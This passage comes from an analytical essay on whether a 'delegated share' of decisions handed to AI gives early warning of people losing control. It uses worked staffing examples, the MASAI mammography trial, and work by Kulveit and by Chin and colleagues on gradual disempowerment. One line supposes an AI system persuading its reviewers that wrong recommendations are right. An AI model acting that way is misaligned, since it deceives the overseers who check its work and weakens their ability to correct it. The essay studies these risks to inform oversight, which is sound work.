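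An insurer also loses money when its software fails, so it will probably keep some assessors. But it will keep only enough to limit its own losses, and it doesn't bear most of the patients' losses. A regulator could require every insurer to run practice days, so that none gained by skipping them. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules will mostly delay the problem, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that adopts one alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

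Organisations might also cut human review for reasons other than competition, such as tight budgets or convenience. A researcher could test this by comparing insurers with public agencies that have no competitors. If the agencies lost the ability to work without AI just as quickly, budgets or convenience would explain the loss better than competition.

### What would come first

For the share to serve as a warning, it has to rise while people can still respond. That will sometimes happen. Suppose an office has 100 officials who can decide claims by hand, and it needs 40 of them to deal with urgent claims if the software fails. It installs the software, stops hiring, and loses a fifth of the remaining officials every year:

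| Years since installation | Delegated share | Officials who can still decide claims | Could they handle the urgent claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 90% | 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 95% | 64 | Yes |
| 4 | 95% | 41 | Only just |
| 5 | 95% | 33 | No |

The share rises well before the office loses the ability to take decisions back, so it is useful as an early warning. But it then stays at 95% for three years, because nearly everything is already delegated. Someone who saw only the share might think things had settled down, even though taking decisions back keeps getting harder. The number of capable officials would have been a far better guide to how much time was left.

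If the office had dismissed its officials on the day the software arrived, the delegated share would have risen at the same time as the office lost control. Control can also be lost before the share rises. If students stop training for a profession in 2027 because they expect AI to take it over, and employers don't automate it until 2030, the share stays at zero for three years while the profession runs out of new entrants. A government can also give up its right to leave a contract for an AI system before the system has decided any cases.

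The share can also lag because it depends on how many planted errors reviewers catch in a test. If reviewers lose skill, the share should rise, but only after somebody repeats the test. An agency that reuses an old catch rate will report the same share while its reviewers get worse. If the Polish result is real, skill can fall within about three months, so a figure published once a year could easily arrive too late.

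### When a high share is harmless and a low one isn't

Delegating more to AI can be safer than delegating less. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, in which radiologists read mammograms from 105,934 women either with AI support or in the standard way, with two readers. With AI, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, were no more common with AI. The trial didn't measure deaths. If the figure counted this change as a step towards losing control, it would discourage something that appears to help patients.

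The trial also shows that reversal can become harder even if nobody loses skill. By its figures, a hospital that went back to the old method would find about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. The better the AI gets, the more people lose by switching it off, and the harder it is for anyone to insist on doing so. The benefit is a good reason to use the AI, but it also means the hospital should find out how it would cope without the AI before it has to.

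The share can be low even when the decisions that matter most have been delegated. If an agency lets software decide which staff to dismiss, the software may dismiss the people who could replace it. Such decisions barely change an average. In the earlier example with three kinds of decision, the effective share was 77%, and a single delegated decision would have to count for as much as 4,500 benefit terminations to raise it to 87%. Any list of decisions reserved for people should therefore include those that would make other decisions hard to take back, such as deleting the old records or closing a training scheme.

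Nobody knows what share would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues say research is still needed to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers no universal safety threshold. It compares what AI systems can do with people's capacity to control them, notes that neither has an agreed unit, and warns that even a gap that isn't growing may already be unsafe. The example office had a threshold of 40 officials, but it applied to staff in one office and could not have been worked out from the share. People's control could also weaken without changing the reported figure if a system persuaded its reviewers that wrong recommendations were right.

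### Control over outcomes

All of this assumes that people lose control when AI takes over their decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example is a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry after a great harvest. On this view, people don't need to control AI systems directly, as long as they can still decide what they want and get it.

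Chin and colleagues say that staying in control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system must also pursue compatible goals. Control depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level, so people can lose it over small matters without losing it over large ones. For example, a parliament may still control a benefits system that decides every claim by software if it can change the rules and see payments change as a result.

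People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Suppose claimants start using AI to write their appeals, and a tribunal receives ten times as many. Its judges still read and decide every case themselves, but people now wait years for a ruling. The delegated share stays at zero throughout, even though the tribunal can no longer do its job.

This definition covers many ordinary failures, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. A slow tribunal is not a point of no return, since the government could appoint more judges. But the definition suggests another test, in which a legislature changes a rule, such as the income limit for a benefit, and measures how long payments take to follow and how many are wrong. If the delay grows every year, people are losing control over the outcome, whatever the delegated share is.

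### What would count for or against the measure

No organisation has published both its delegated share and the results of regular tests of how well its staff work without AI, so nobody knows whether one predicts the other. A government could find out by introducing the same AI software in 50 offices in random order, reporting the share every quarter, and regularly having staff work without the software. The results would support the measure if offices where the share rose most later did worst without the AI, and if the rise came early enough to retrain staff. They would count against it if staff lost the ability to do the work before the share rose, or if offices with high shares kept coping well without the AI.

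A useful warning must also avoid false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 50 offices eventually fail the test, and 16 of them had earlier had shares above 60%. If 24 of the 30 offices that passed had also been above 60%, the warning would be worthless, because it would have flagged 80% of both groups. If only 6 of the 30 had been, it would be useful, though managers would still need to look at each office's staffing and contracts before acting.

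Good test results from individual offices would only partly carry over to a whole society. An office that has lost its skilled staff can improve its results by borrowing some from the next town, but this won't work if every office has lost them. A government should therefore sometimes switch off the AI in many offices on the same day, particularly those that share a supplier, because a failure at the supplier would stop them all at once.
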